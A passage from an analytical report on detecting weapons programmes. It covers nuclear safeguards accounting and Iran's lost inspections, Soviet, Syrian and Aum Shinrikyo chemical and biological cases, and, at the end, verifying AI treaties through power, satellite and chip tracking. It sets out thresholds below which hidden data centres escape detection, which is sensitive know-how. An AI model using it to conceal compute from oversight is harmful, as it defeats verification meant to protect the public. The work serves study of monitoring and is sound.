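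The next table repeats the calculation for plants of different sizes with the same percentage error.

| Plutonium handled in a year | Measurement error | Chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg (5% false alarms) | Same, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 99% | 95% |
| 400 kg | 4 kg | 64% | 37% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 26% | 9% |
| 1,600 kg | 16 kg | 13% | 3% |

To reach 90 per cent at the 800 kg plant, the operator would have to cut the error to about 0.3 per cent. The problem arises because the error grows with the size of the plant, while one bomb's worth of material is a fixed amount.

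More frequent accounting makes a gradual loss easier to detect if the errors are independent. Suppose the same plant calculates its MUF every month, each time with an error of 1 per cent of that month's plutonium. Over a year, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, leaving a total error of about 2.3 kg, and the chance of detecting a gradual loss of 8 kg rises to 97 per cent. But a scale that reads slightly high in January probably reads high in February too. If the entire error repeats each month in this way, it adds up to 8 kg again over the year, and the chance of detection falls back to 26 per cent. Monthly accounting would still help detect a sudden theft, since 8 kg missing in one month would be twelve times that month's error.

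Inspectors therefore supplement the accounts with seals and cameras to find out whether anyone has moved material without recording it, and they compare the building with its declared design.

### Iraq's undeclared sites

All these methods apply to material and places that inspectors know about. Before 1991, Iraq accepted inspections at its declared sites while running an extensive secret programme elsewhere. The programme's scale became clear only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. Allison and Herzog name undeclared sites and purchases from abroad as the loopholes this case exposed.

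Iraq's secret programme went undetected because inspections covered too little, and better measurement would have done little to find it. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a state that diverts declared material, but only one secret programme in five uses such material. They would then catch 18 per cent of secret programmes, and raising the 90 per cent to 99 would increase that only to about 20 per cent. Iraq's clean inspection record was evidence about its declared sites, but it provided almost none about buildings the inspectors had never entered.

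The IAEA already had the right to request a special inspection at other locations when a state's information was inadequate. But it has to consult the state first, and it needs some reason to suspect a particular place.

### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1993, the IAEA started a programme to check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could introduce some new measures under existing agreements, such as taking swabs in places its inspectors already visited. Other measures required states to grant it new powers, which it set out in 1997 in a model agreement called the Additional Protocol.

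A state that accepts the protocol has to report more of its nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places. For example, ordinary safeguards don't apply to uranium mining, but under the protocol the state must report on its uranium mines and the plants that process their ore. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium from somewhere, so these reports give inspectors another chance to notice a discrepancy.

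With this wider access, the IAEA can sometimes conclude that *all* the nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. It can't draw that conclusion about a state without a protocol in force, and states can decline one.

### What dust can show

Environmental sampling gives inspectors evidence that doesn't depend on the state's accounts. An inspector wipes a cloth over surfaces in a building and sends it to a laboratory, which screens it for radioactivity and for elements such as uranium and plutonium. The laboratory can then dissolve the whole sample and measure its average composition, or pick out individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across.

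One way to analyse a particle is to fire a beam of ions at it, which knocks charged atoms off the surface. A mass spectrometer separates these atoms by weight, so the laboratory can work out what proportion of the uranium is uranium-235. In natural uranium it is about 0.7 per cent, and a much higher proportion means that somebody has enriched the uranium.

Measuring particles one at a time matters because an average can hide a rare one. Suppose a cloth picks up 999 particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size that is 60 per cent uranium-235. The average is about 0.76 per cent uranium-235, close to that of natural uranium. But the one enriched particle shows that highly enriched uranium has been in the building, or at least on something brought into it.

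That uncertainty limits what inspectors can prove from a swab. A particle may have arrived on second-hand equipment, and its composition doesn't show how much material there was or where the rest went. Inspectors found uranium traces at undeclared sites in Iran, and Western officials suspect the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Iran says its nuclear programme is entirely peaceful. Inspectors had good reason to question Iran about the traces but couldn't force it to answer.

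### Failures of detection and failures of response

In Iraq, detection failed, and other governments couldn't respond to a programme they didn't know about. By contrast, American and British intelligence watched the Khan network supply Libya for years before they acted. Waiting can be sensible if it reveals more of a network, but it also gives the customer time to make progress.

North Korea's case had elements of both failures. Its activities in the early 1990s showed how hard it was for inspectors to verify that a state's declaration was accurate and complete. It later tested nuclear weapons openly, so better inspection couldn't have made other governments any more certain that it had them. But those governments had no way of removing the weapons without consequences they were unwilling to accept.

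These cases need different remedies. More inspectors or better sensors might have found Iraq's programme earlier, but they would have done little to stop a government that had accepted the consequences of being discovered. Similarly, better screening software does little if a DNA supplier ships flagged orders anyway.

Even when inspectors report a violation, the IAEA's 35-member board can take a long time to act. In September 2005, the board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement but set no date for reporting this to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*. In June 2025, it again found Iran in non-compliance, over concerns that had been unresolved for more than six years. The UK government (2026) notes that the board has a duty to report such findings to the Council but delayed doing so to give Iran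 more time.

The board finally reported Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years (Murphy 2026, Reuters). Twenty-three members voted for the report and three against. The Council can impose sanctions, but The Philadelphia Inquirer considers that unlikely because Russia and China, Iran's allies, can veto them. A government that counts on such a veto has less reason to fear detection. Iran did suffer a very large penalty, but from outside the Council.

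### What inspectors lost in Iran

The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day before June 2025. They knew a lot about the declared uranium, and had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg that the IAEA estimated Iran had enriched to 60 per cent. The other 8 kg contained less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity.

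They knew much less about everything else. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and after that inspectors could not enter the workshops that make and test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency doesn't know the precise location of one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants. Inspectors had planned to examine the plant in June 2025, but the war began first.

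Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's finding, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. An agreement in September was supposed to restart inspections. Al-Monitor (2025) reports that by November inspectors had visited some of the 13 undamaged facilities but none of the seven that the strikes hit. Iran ended the agreement that month, and new American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 again halted all inspections. Inspectors have since returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September.

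The 440.9 kg contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn uranium in this form into bomb parts within one to three weeks. Inspectors are supposed to detect a loss within a month. By mid-November 2026, they had been unable to check the stockpile for 17 months. They had also lost track of about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium.

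Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said in June that the "widespread impression" was that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium remained where it had been before the strikes, near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In February, the IAEA had seen regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of an entrance to the tunnels there, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. Satellite images can show a lorry at the entrance, but the IAEA would need to go inside to learn whether containers were missing.

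In its report of 13 November, the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no declared material. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), from the Iranian news site Tabnak, correctly stresses that this doesn't prove that Iran diverted any. But the lack of evidence of diversion isn't reassuring either, because the inspectors who would have found such evidence weren't there.

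Returning to the sites would not immediately settle the matter. Inspectors normally rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits that saves them from measuring everything from scratch. If they returned and found 400 kg of the 440.9 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. It might be under rubble or in an undeclared workshop. The strikes may have set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also created an innocent explanation for missing material.

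PBS reports that the Iranian government argues normal safeguards are "legally untenable" while it is under threat of attack. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The IAEA replies that no circumstances suspend Iran's obligations. Iran's refusal to cooperate fully began years before the strikes, so they can't explain all of it. Still, a government that expects another attack has an obvious reason not to reveal where it keeps its uranium.

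In November the US State Department offered US$20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran objected that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy for Washington, and Grossi promised to protect confidential information. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that Grossi has proposed gradual measures to bring the inspectors back. Partial access would be useful, but how useful depends heavily on which sites Iran opens. Inspectors would learn little from another visit to Bushehr about the uranium last stored in the tunnels.

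### Listening for explosions

A state may want to test a bomb before relying on it. The organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not yet entered into force, runs a worldwide network that uses four kinds of measurement to detect such tests.

Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground. Analysts can calculate where the vibrations started by comparing their arrival times at several stations. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake usually happens when two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the two tend to produce different mixtures of waves. Infrasound stations detect sound in the air that is too low-pitched for people to hear, and hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans.

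These three methods can reveal an explosion but can't prove it was nuclear. Radionuclide stations can provide that proof by collecting particles and gases from the air and checking them for the radioactive products of a nuclear explosion. Wind may take days to carry these products to a station, and an underground test may leak too little to detect.

Combining the methods helps because a radioactive gas provides new information rather than another reading of the same vibration. A good follow-up test in a search for plotters helps for the same reason. Suppose the network records 100 earthquakes a day and its software mistakes one in 10,000 for an explosion. It would raise three or four false alarms a year, few enough for experts to examine each one closely and look for radioactivity downwind.

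The network's developers also have far more data than anyone hunting for terrorists. Earthquakes happen every day, and decades of Cold War tests provide real examples of nuclear explosions. Small explosions are still hard to identify because their signals are weaker and there are many more small earthquakes to confuse them with.

North Korea's tests confirm that the network's instruments work on explosions as large as those, but they don't show how many secret tests the network would miss. North Korea announced its tests, whereas a state trying to hide one would probably choose a smaller explosion and say nothing.

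Detecting a test also comes too late to prevent the first bomb, because the state must already have built the device. The network's preventive value lies in deterrence and in making it harder for a state to develop better weapons in secret. If a state needed three tests and the network had a 90 per cent chance of detecting each one independently, the chance of missing all three would be one in a thousand. Allison and Herzog point out that computer simulation can increasingly replace work that once required full-scale testing. If a state needs fewer tests as a result, the network has fewer chances to detect one.

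### Where machine learning helps

The test-ban organisation uses machine learning to distinguish earthquakes from nuclear explosions. Allison and Herzog also describe intelligence agencies searching trade, shipping and financial records for patterns of illicit purchasing, and the IAEA using AI in remote monitoring and inspections. Image and video analysis can flag anomalies, such as an unexpected movement in camera footage, which reduces the amount of routine material inspectors have to watch. Researchers have combined satellite heat measurements with AI to look for nuclear facilities. The early results are promising, but states deliberately disguise the signs of these facilities.

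Software probably helps most where sensors produce more data than people can review. It should do well on years of footage from a camera in a storage room where almost nothing is supposed to happen. Searching trade records is harder, because a pump or a strong metal tube may have many lawful uses. In Iran, the main problem is lack of access, and no analysis of the available data can replace counting the containers.

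New tools may also reach inspectors slowly. Allison and Herzog warn that useful algorithms can go unused for years because of worries about sovereignty and commercial secrecy, or because the IAEA first has to validate them. Some of that delay is reasonable. Accusing a state of building a bomb can have terrible consequences, so the agency must be able to explain why its software raised an alarm.

### Why nuclear programmes are easier to find

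False alarms are a much smaller problem in nuclear monitoring than in a search for lone attackers. Suppose one of 190 states has a secret programme, and inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it and a 1 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average, they would raise about 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so nearly a third of their alarms would be correct. If one person in a million were a plotter, a search with the same error rates would produce about one correct alarm in 11,000.

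The material is also a good chokepoint. Few lawful businesses handle plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so inspectors have far fewer harmless users to rule out than a DNA supplier does. Producing either usually requires large plants, which take time to build and give off heat and other detectable emissions. Particles may remain on a plant's walls even after a programme ends. Nearly every state has joined the treaty, so inspectors often have permission to look before they suspect anything.

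The later stages of a weapons programme offer fewer of these advantages. Allison and Herzog explain that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory with few outward signs. Monitoring therefore concentrates on the material, and losing track of an existing stockpile is so serious because a state that has hidden enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb no longer needs the large enrichment plant that inspectors are best at finding.

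3D printing and computer-controlled machine tools could also shrink the earlier stages by letting a state make parts that it once had to import past export controls. The finished plant would still give off the heat that Montgomery points to.

Iran's consent to inspection is already weakening, and inspectors there lost access much faster than advances in concealment could have shut them out. Other governments may conclude that refusing inspection invites an attack, or that admitting inspectors helps an enemy choose its targets. If more governments reach the second conclusion, inspectors could have fewer places to inspect, even with better instruments than ever.

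## Chemical and biological weapons programmes found and missed

Foreign inspectors first entered a Soviet biological weapons laboratory in January 1991. By then the Soviet Union had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, for almost 16 years and had violated it the whole time. Western governments had satellites, spies and good reasons for suspicion, but they badly underestimated the programme until one of its institute directors defected.

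### Laboratories with a cover story

Soviet work on biological weapons began around 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) divides it into two generations. The first relied on pathogens found in nature. The second followed a secret decision, made between 1969 and 1971, to improve on them with genetic engineering. It lasted until President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992.

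Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants in the Soviet biological weapons programme. The non-military sites worked under the cover of civilian ministries, the Academy of Sciences and Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical enterprise. Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) describe two cover stories for a Biopreparat institute. Local people heard that it did civilian work, which made up about 15 per cent of what it did. People who knew more heard that it worked on defences against germ weapons. Only staff with a special clearance officially knew that the work was offensive.

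At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance. A foreign agency that recruited an employee at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of picking one of them. Many others must have guessed what those 30 knew, and one of the programme's senior scientists thought only a child could have failed to guess. But a laboratory technician's guess is much weaker evidence than a director's account.

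### An island seen from above

*The Enigma of Soviet BW*, by the CIA analysts Lexow and Hoptman, describes how American intelligence tried to identify a test site on Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea. In 1951, American intelligence received a report by a former German intelligence officer that named the island. High-altitude photographs taken in 1957 showed more than 150 buildings, barracks for about 1,400 people, and five outlying sites, each with a tower.

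The analysts first took the site for a germ weapons range, then began to doubt it. The grids for measuring how an agent spreads looked too small. They could see no proper airstrip, and people seemed to live on a smaller island directly downwind. The analysts also reasoned that an advanced programme "should have surfaced" since the war, as the Soviet nuclear and chemical programmes had. Their article concludes that there was no firm evidence of an offensive programme.

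They had found the right island. According to Zilinskas, it was the Soviet Union's preferred site for large open-air tests from 1936, and its only site for them after the 1950s.

The analysts put too much weight on finding no evidence. If they had put the chance of a programme at 50 per cent, and the chance that a real one would stay hidden at 80 per cent, finding nothing should have lowered their estimate only to 44 per cent. Better cameras and image-recognition software would have shown the towers more clearly, but not what people released near them. The software would also have had very few confirmed biological weapons test ranges to train on.

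Suspicion had grown stronger by the 1980s. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency judged the Soviet effort too large for any peaceful or protective purpose. The CIA was confident that tests had taken place but could not firmly link them to the new agents it thought the Soviets were developing.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the first reports to a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt that October. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19. They had held this evidence for months without knowing that it mattered.

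The State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* attributed the outbreak to an accident at the military facility, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, told the US Senate in 1989 that the meat explanation was plausible. The accident explanation was correct, but the agencies' earlier claim that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia had proved unsubstantiated, which gave him some reason to distrust them.

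Meselson changed his mind after he led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. Preserved tissue showed that victims had inhaled the spores, and mapping showed that nearly all of them had been in a narrow band downwind of Compound 19. People involved in the programme later revealed that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. Outside scientists took more than 13 years to settle where the anthrax came from, and even then they disagreed about whether the release was less than a gram or several pounds. The quantity mattered because the treaty allows small amounts for defensive research.

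### Defectors and visitors

The best evidence about the Soviet biological weapons programme came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992. Both came from the supposedly civilian side of the programme, and Zilinskas points out in an earlier article that the larger and more important military part stayed secret.

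Pasechnik gave Britain and the United States enough evidence to press President Mikhail Gorbachev for access. Months of negotiation over the terms gave the institutes time to clean up. When a joint team visited four of them in January 1991, officials at one closed the plague laboratories, citing quarantine rules. At Vector, technicians said they were working on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that machines for milling powder were used to grind salt. Alibek, who had taken part on the Soviet side, later confirmed the deception.

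A new agreement in 1992 allowed visits to non-military sites at short notice. Over the next two years, inspectors saw hardened buildings for large-scale production, chambers for testing aerosols and space for weapon-filling lines. The visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of those sites and provided good evidence that the programme had continued after 1975.

The inspections could not establish that the Soviet biological weapons programme had ended. Inspectors never got into the military laboratories, and a fermenter that once grew anthrax can later make vaccine. Russia insisted on return visits to American and British sites, then on detailed rules before any visit to its own military sites, and the process had collapsed by 1996. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes two historians of the programme who call the present situation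 "ambiguous and unsatisfactory".

### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included verification and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text, according to the University of Maryland slides. Countries signed it in 1972 without creating a body to check compliance.

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (2002) that few governments had expected the United States to reject the negotiating format as well as the draft. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, the main American objections were that the protocol would not verify compliance effectively, would let violators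 claim to be complying, and would expose the secrets of biotechnology firms and biodefence laboratories.

In 1994, Russian inspectors used their right to a return visit to inspect two Pfizer plants. Pfizer agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened, and the drug industry's angry reaction contributed to the rejection seven years later.

The experience in Russia gives some support to the first objection, since inspectors could not get a full answer even with a defector's detailed guidance. But a weak inspection is misleading only if governments read too much into it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has a programme, and inspectors would find 30 per cent of such programmes. A clean report should lower the estimate only slightly, to about 7 per cent. But regular visits would also have forced the Soviet institutes to keep up their cover stories in front of experts for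 years, and a slip like the one at Vector might have come much earlier.

Members resumed work on the question in 2022, when they set up a working group. The United Nations (2026) says the group's mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures". Progress has been slow. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) records that two weeks of talks in August 2025 ended with a procedural report, after delegates debated what "consensus" should mean in the reports of a proposed science advisory body. The group was due to meet again in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

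### Chemical inspections and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a verification system, which the biological treaty lacks. Members must declare their weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle certain listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely check the declared sites and watch the destruction of declared weapons. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023.

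The treaty allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect a place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No government has ever asked for one. A government that did would risk revealing its intelligence sources, being embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and being challenged in return.

The right to request a challenge inspection deters very little if nobody uses it. If a state thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of a challenge, and a 50 per cent chance that inspectors would then find its weapons, it would estimate its chance of being caught at 1 per cent. In the simple inspection game described earlier, the state would comply only if its loss from being caught were more than 99 times its gain from the weapons.

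Syria joined the treaty in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy in the middle of a civil war. But inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and in April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, and found that the sarin had most likely been made with a chemical from the country's original stockpile.

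Inspectors had learned from Iraq's nuclear programme that destroying everything on a list does not show that the list is complete. If Syria had declared 99 per cent of its stock, it would still have kept about 13 tonnes. Its forces also used chlorine, which waterworks worldwide keep for disinfection, so even a complete declaration of the sarin would not have removed the danger. As with the Soviet programme, the best chance of a full answer came only after the regime had fallen. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 has promised to help inspectors account for the rest.

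### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, a lot of money and several trained scientists. On 20 March 1995, its members released sarin on underground trains in Tokyo, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital.

Aum Shinrikyo had been conspicuous for years. In 1989, a lawyer who represented families of its members disappeared with his wife and baby son, and an Aum badge was found in their home. In 1993, people living near the cult's building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell. The cult was trying to spray anthrax, but it had used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Front companies bought chemicals for the cult in quantities that no religious group could need.

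In June 1994, the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. The police suspected an innocent man who lived nearby and kept chemicals at home. The attack had left his wife in a coma. In July, villagers near the cult's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of fumes. Soil tests there in November found sarin residue, and a national newspaper reported it on 1 January 1995, eleven weeks before the Tokyo attack.

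By then the police had better evidence than most surveillance systems would produce, but several things held them back. Aum was a registered religious organisation, and officials were wary of seeming to persecute a faith. Each prefecture had its own police force, so different investigators handled the complaints, the purchases and the Matsumoto killings. Making sarin was also not a specific crime in Japan until parliament made it one a month after the attack.

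Tokyo police gained firmer grounds to act when cult members kidnapped a man in the city at the end of February. The police planned to raid the cult on 22 March, but its leaders expected a raid and attacked two days earlier, apparently to disrupt the investigation. Suspects who learn that they are under suspicion can attack before the police are ready to act.

Software that linked records across prefectures might well have connected the front companies to the compound before the Matsumoto attack, when making that connection could have saved the most lives. After the soil tests, a better detector would have added little, because the police needed a law against making the weapon and one force responsible for the whole case.

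The failed anthrax attack is reassuring only while the necessary skill remains hard to acquire. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. Aum was an organised group, and they expect such groups to turn this help into practical ability more easily than lone actors, because a group can pool skills and equipment.

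### What there is to find

The three kinds of weapon leave very different amounts of evidence.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful users of the same materials | Few | Much of the chemical industry | Hospitals, universities, vaccine makers |
| Facilities | Usually a large plant to make the material | A factory for an arsenal, one building for a terrorist attack | Large plants for an arsenal, possibly one laboratory for a contagious agent |
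| Lead time | Often years to make the material, then weeks to make bomb parts | Possibly short for a state with a chemical industry | Possibly short once the strain and the skills exist |
| What inspectors can count | Kilograms of plutonium or uranium | Tonnes of declared agents and listed chemicals | Very little, because organisms multiply |

The significant quantity that guides nuclear inspectors has no equivalent for living organisms, because a state can grow a stockpile from a sample so small that nobody would notice it was gone. The state may not even need to keep a stockpile. According to Wampler and Blanton, the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, so an inspector could have found its stores empty a few months before a war.

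A large chemical arsenal can be hard to hide because it needs tonnes of agent and somewhere to keep it. But Robinson (2002) warned that a desperate state could use its civilian chemical industry for "crash acquisition" of weapons. Routine inspections would then provide little warning, because the plants involved might have been making lawful products when inspectors last visited.

The size of the Soviet programme did not make up for these difficulties. Its buildings were visible and thousands of people worked in them, but almost everything a satellite or visitor could see had a civilian explanation. The weapons work differed from civilian work in its purpose, which insiders knew but cameras could not record. Protecting and rewarding insiders who come forward may do more to expose such a programme than adding another satellite.

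### Watching for the outbreak instead

If preparation is so hard to see, governments could look for the disease instead. Infected people shed the pathogen's genetic material, so laboratories can test a city's sewage for known pathogens. They can also sequence (read the genetic code of) everything in a sample and use software to pick out anything that is unfamiliar or appears engineered. Testing sewage requires no suspect or search warrant, and a false alarm does not put any individual under suspicion.

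False alarms are also fairly easy to check. If 1,000 sites test their sewage daily with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, they will raise about one false alarm a day. If each site then tests a second sample, and the two tests' errors are independent, a false alarm will pass both tests only about once every three years. Contamination in the laboratory could spoil both samples, so a different laboratory should run the second test.

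The difficulty is that detection takes time. Suppose one person brings a new virus to a city of a million people, infections double every three days, and the test detects the virus once one person in 1,000 is infected. Detection would take ten doublings, or about 30 days. A test ten times as sensitive would detect the virus on about day 20, with 100 people infected instead of 1,000. Those ten days could save many lives if vaccines, protective equipment and plans for isolating patients are ready. But travellers may already have carried the virus elsewhere, and no test of this kind can prevent the first infections.

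Detecting infections helps much less with agents that don't spread from person to person. By the time the first anthrax patient sees a doctor, everyone the cloud will infect has already breathed it in, although a quick diagnosis would let the others take antibiotics in time. Sarin acts within minutes and causes no infection to detect.

A government can also hide an outbreak. Zilinskas describes an open-air test on Vozrozhdeniya Island in which smallpox accidentally drifted to a research ship, infected a scientist, then spread to other people and killed several of them. The Soviet Union did not tell the world. Testing sewage from international flights would get around some of this secrecy, but only once infected people had started to travel.

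The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2002) called for better disease surveillance, both for its own sake and because it may help distinguish natural outbreaks from deliberate ones, but warned against letting it distract governments from more effective measures. Disease surveillance can also help prevention by revealing weapons programmes through their accidents. The Sverdlovsk outbreak was a much clearer sign of the Soviet programme than the photographs of the island had been. With modern sequencing and access to the victims, scientists might have identified the source in weeks.

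### The cases nobody hears about

These histories are a poor guide to how often surveillance succeeds, because intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep their successes secret. Publicity could expose an informant or show the next group what to avoid. Suppose agencies face 20 secret programmes. They quietly stop eight and never find another eight, and the remaining four become public after an attack, an accident or a defection. The public record would then contain four failures and no successes, although the agencies had stopped 40 per cent of the programmes.

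Undiscovered programmes distort the record in the other direction. Aum and the Soviet Union were large organisations that had accidents and made enemies among people who knew them. A smaller, more careful group might have left none of the signs that look obvious in these two cases.

False alarms are also easy to overlook, though they can do lasting harm. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but security officers kept telling Soviet scientists that the American programme continued. American intelligence had encouraged that belief by feeding Moscow false information through double agents until 1971. According to the University of Maryland slides, the available Politburo documents never mention this deception, so it may have had little influence on the decision to expand the Soviet programme. In August 1972, Soviet officials visited former American weapons laboratories that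 were being converted to cancer research, but the conversion had hardly begun and they left unimpressed.

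## Watching AI development and autonomous agents

An advanced AI system is harder to develop in secret than a biological weapon, because training one takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few factories can make. Governments could monitor those chips much as inspectors monitor plutonium. No treaty assigns anyone to do this yet, so most of the evidence comes from feasibility studies, which estimate what an observer could see. Once trained, a system can run on far fewer chips, so observers have to monitor what it does instead of the chips it uses.

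### What a large training run exposes

Researchers often measure computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, or about 150 megawatts with their servers and network equipment. At that rate of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the 16,384 H100s Meta used to train its Llama 3 model would have drawn about 25 megawatts, and a hidden site with 10,000 chips would draw about 15 megawatts.

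Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, so the site needs a lot of cooling equipment. It also needs staff to deal with breakdowns. Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If breakdowns rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour. Technicians have to replug cables and clean optical parts by hand, and any of them might tell outsiders about the site.

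A site drawing 15 megawatts would not stand out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with capacities above 10 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power day and night. An electricity company could give inspectors a list of customers with this pattern of use, but it couldn't tell them which one was training a banned AI system.

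### Finding a hidden site

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how small a site can be before each detection method fails. The table uses their rougher figure of 1 kilowatt per chip to show what a satellite could detect.

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building that size |
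| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

Researchers have concluded that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts if nobody tries to hide them. Their conclusion rests largely on one test, in which Joshua Clymer's image-recognition software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is too few to establish much about small sites, because software that detects half of them would still miss all four about one time in 16.

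The research group Epoch AI, which looks for data centres in public records and satellite images, is less optimistic. It warns that it can miss sites below 100 megawatts, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Both figures could be right, because recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than knowing which photograph to check. If software searched a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 ordinary buildings.

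Satellites are more useful for checking sites already announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, with their owners' announcements. The activity on the ground did not always match the announcements.

Watching AI development would be harder if a state tried to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 chips would be difficult, but that nobody could rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. Teague and colleagues found that the heat from a data centre on the seabed would usually be hard to detect, but that its construction and maintenance would be much more visible because they need specialised shipyards and vessels. Repairs would also be so difficult that a state would more likely build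 underground or disguise the site as ordinary industry.

These studies can show what hiding a data centre would cost and which signs would remain, but not how often a determined state would be caught. None of them hid a data centre and sent someone to look for it, whereas the testers of DNA suppliers placed disguised orders to see whether the suppliers would catch them. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than the public research describes.

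Whether missing a site of 10,000 chips matters depends on what the treaty forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed number of arithmetic operations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach the lowest limit in about three days but would need almost eight years to reach the highest. Even 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed the lowest limit in a month.

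### Tracking the chips

Because small sites are hard to find, most proposals would also track the chips. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC manufactures almost all of the advanced processors, and three firms supply the fast memory they need. Inspectors at those factories could record each new chip and follow it to a data centre. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations.

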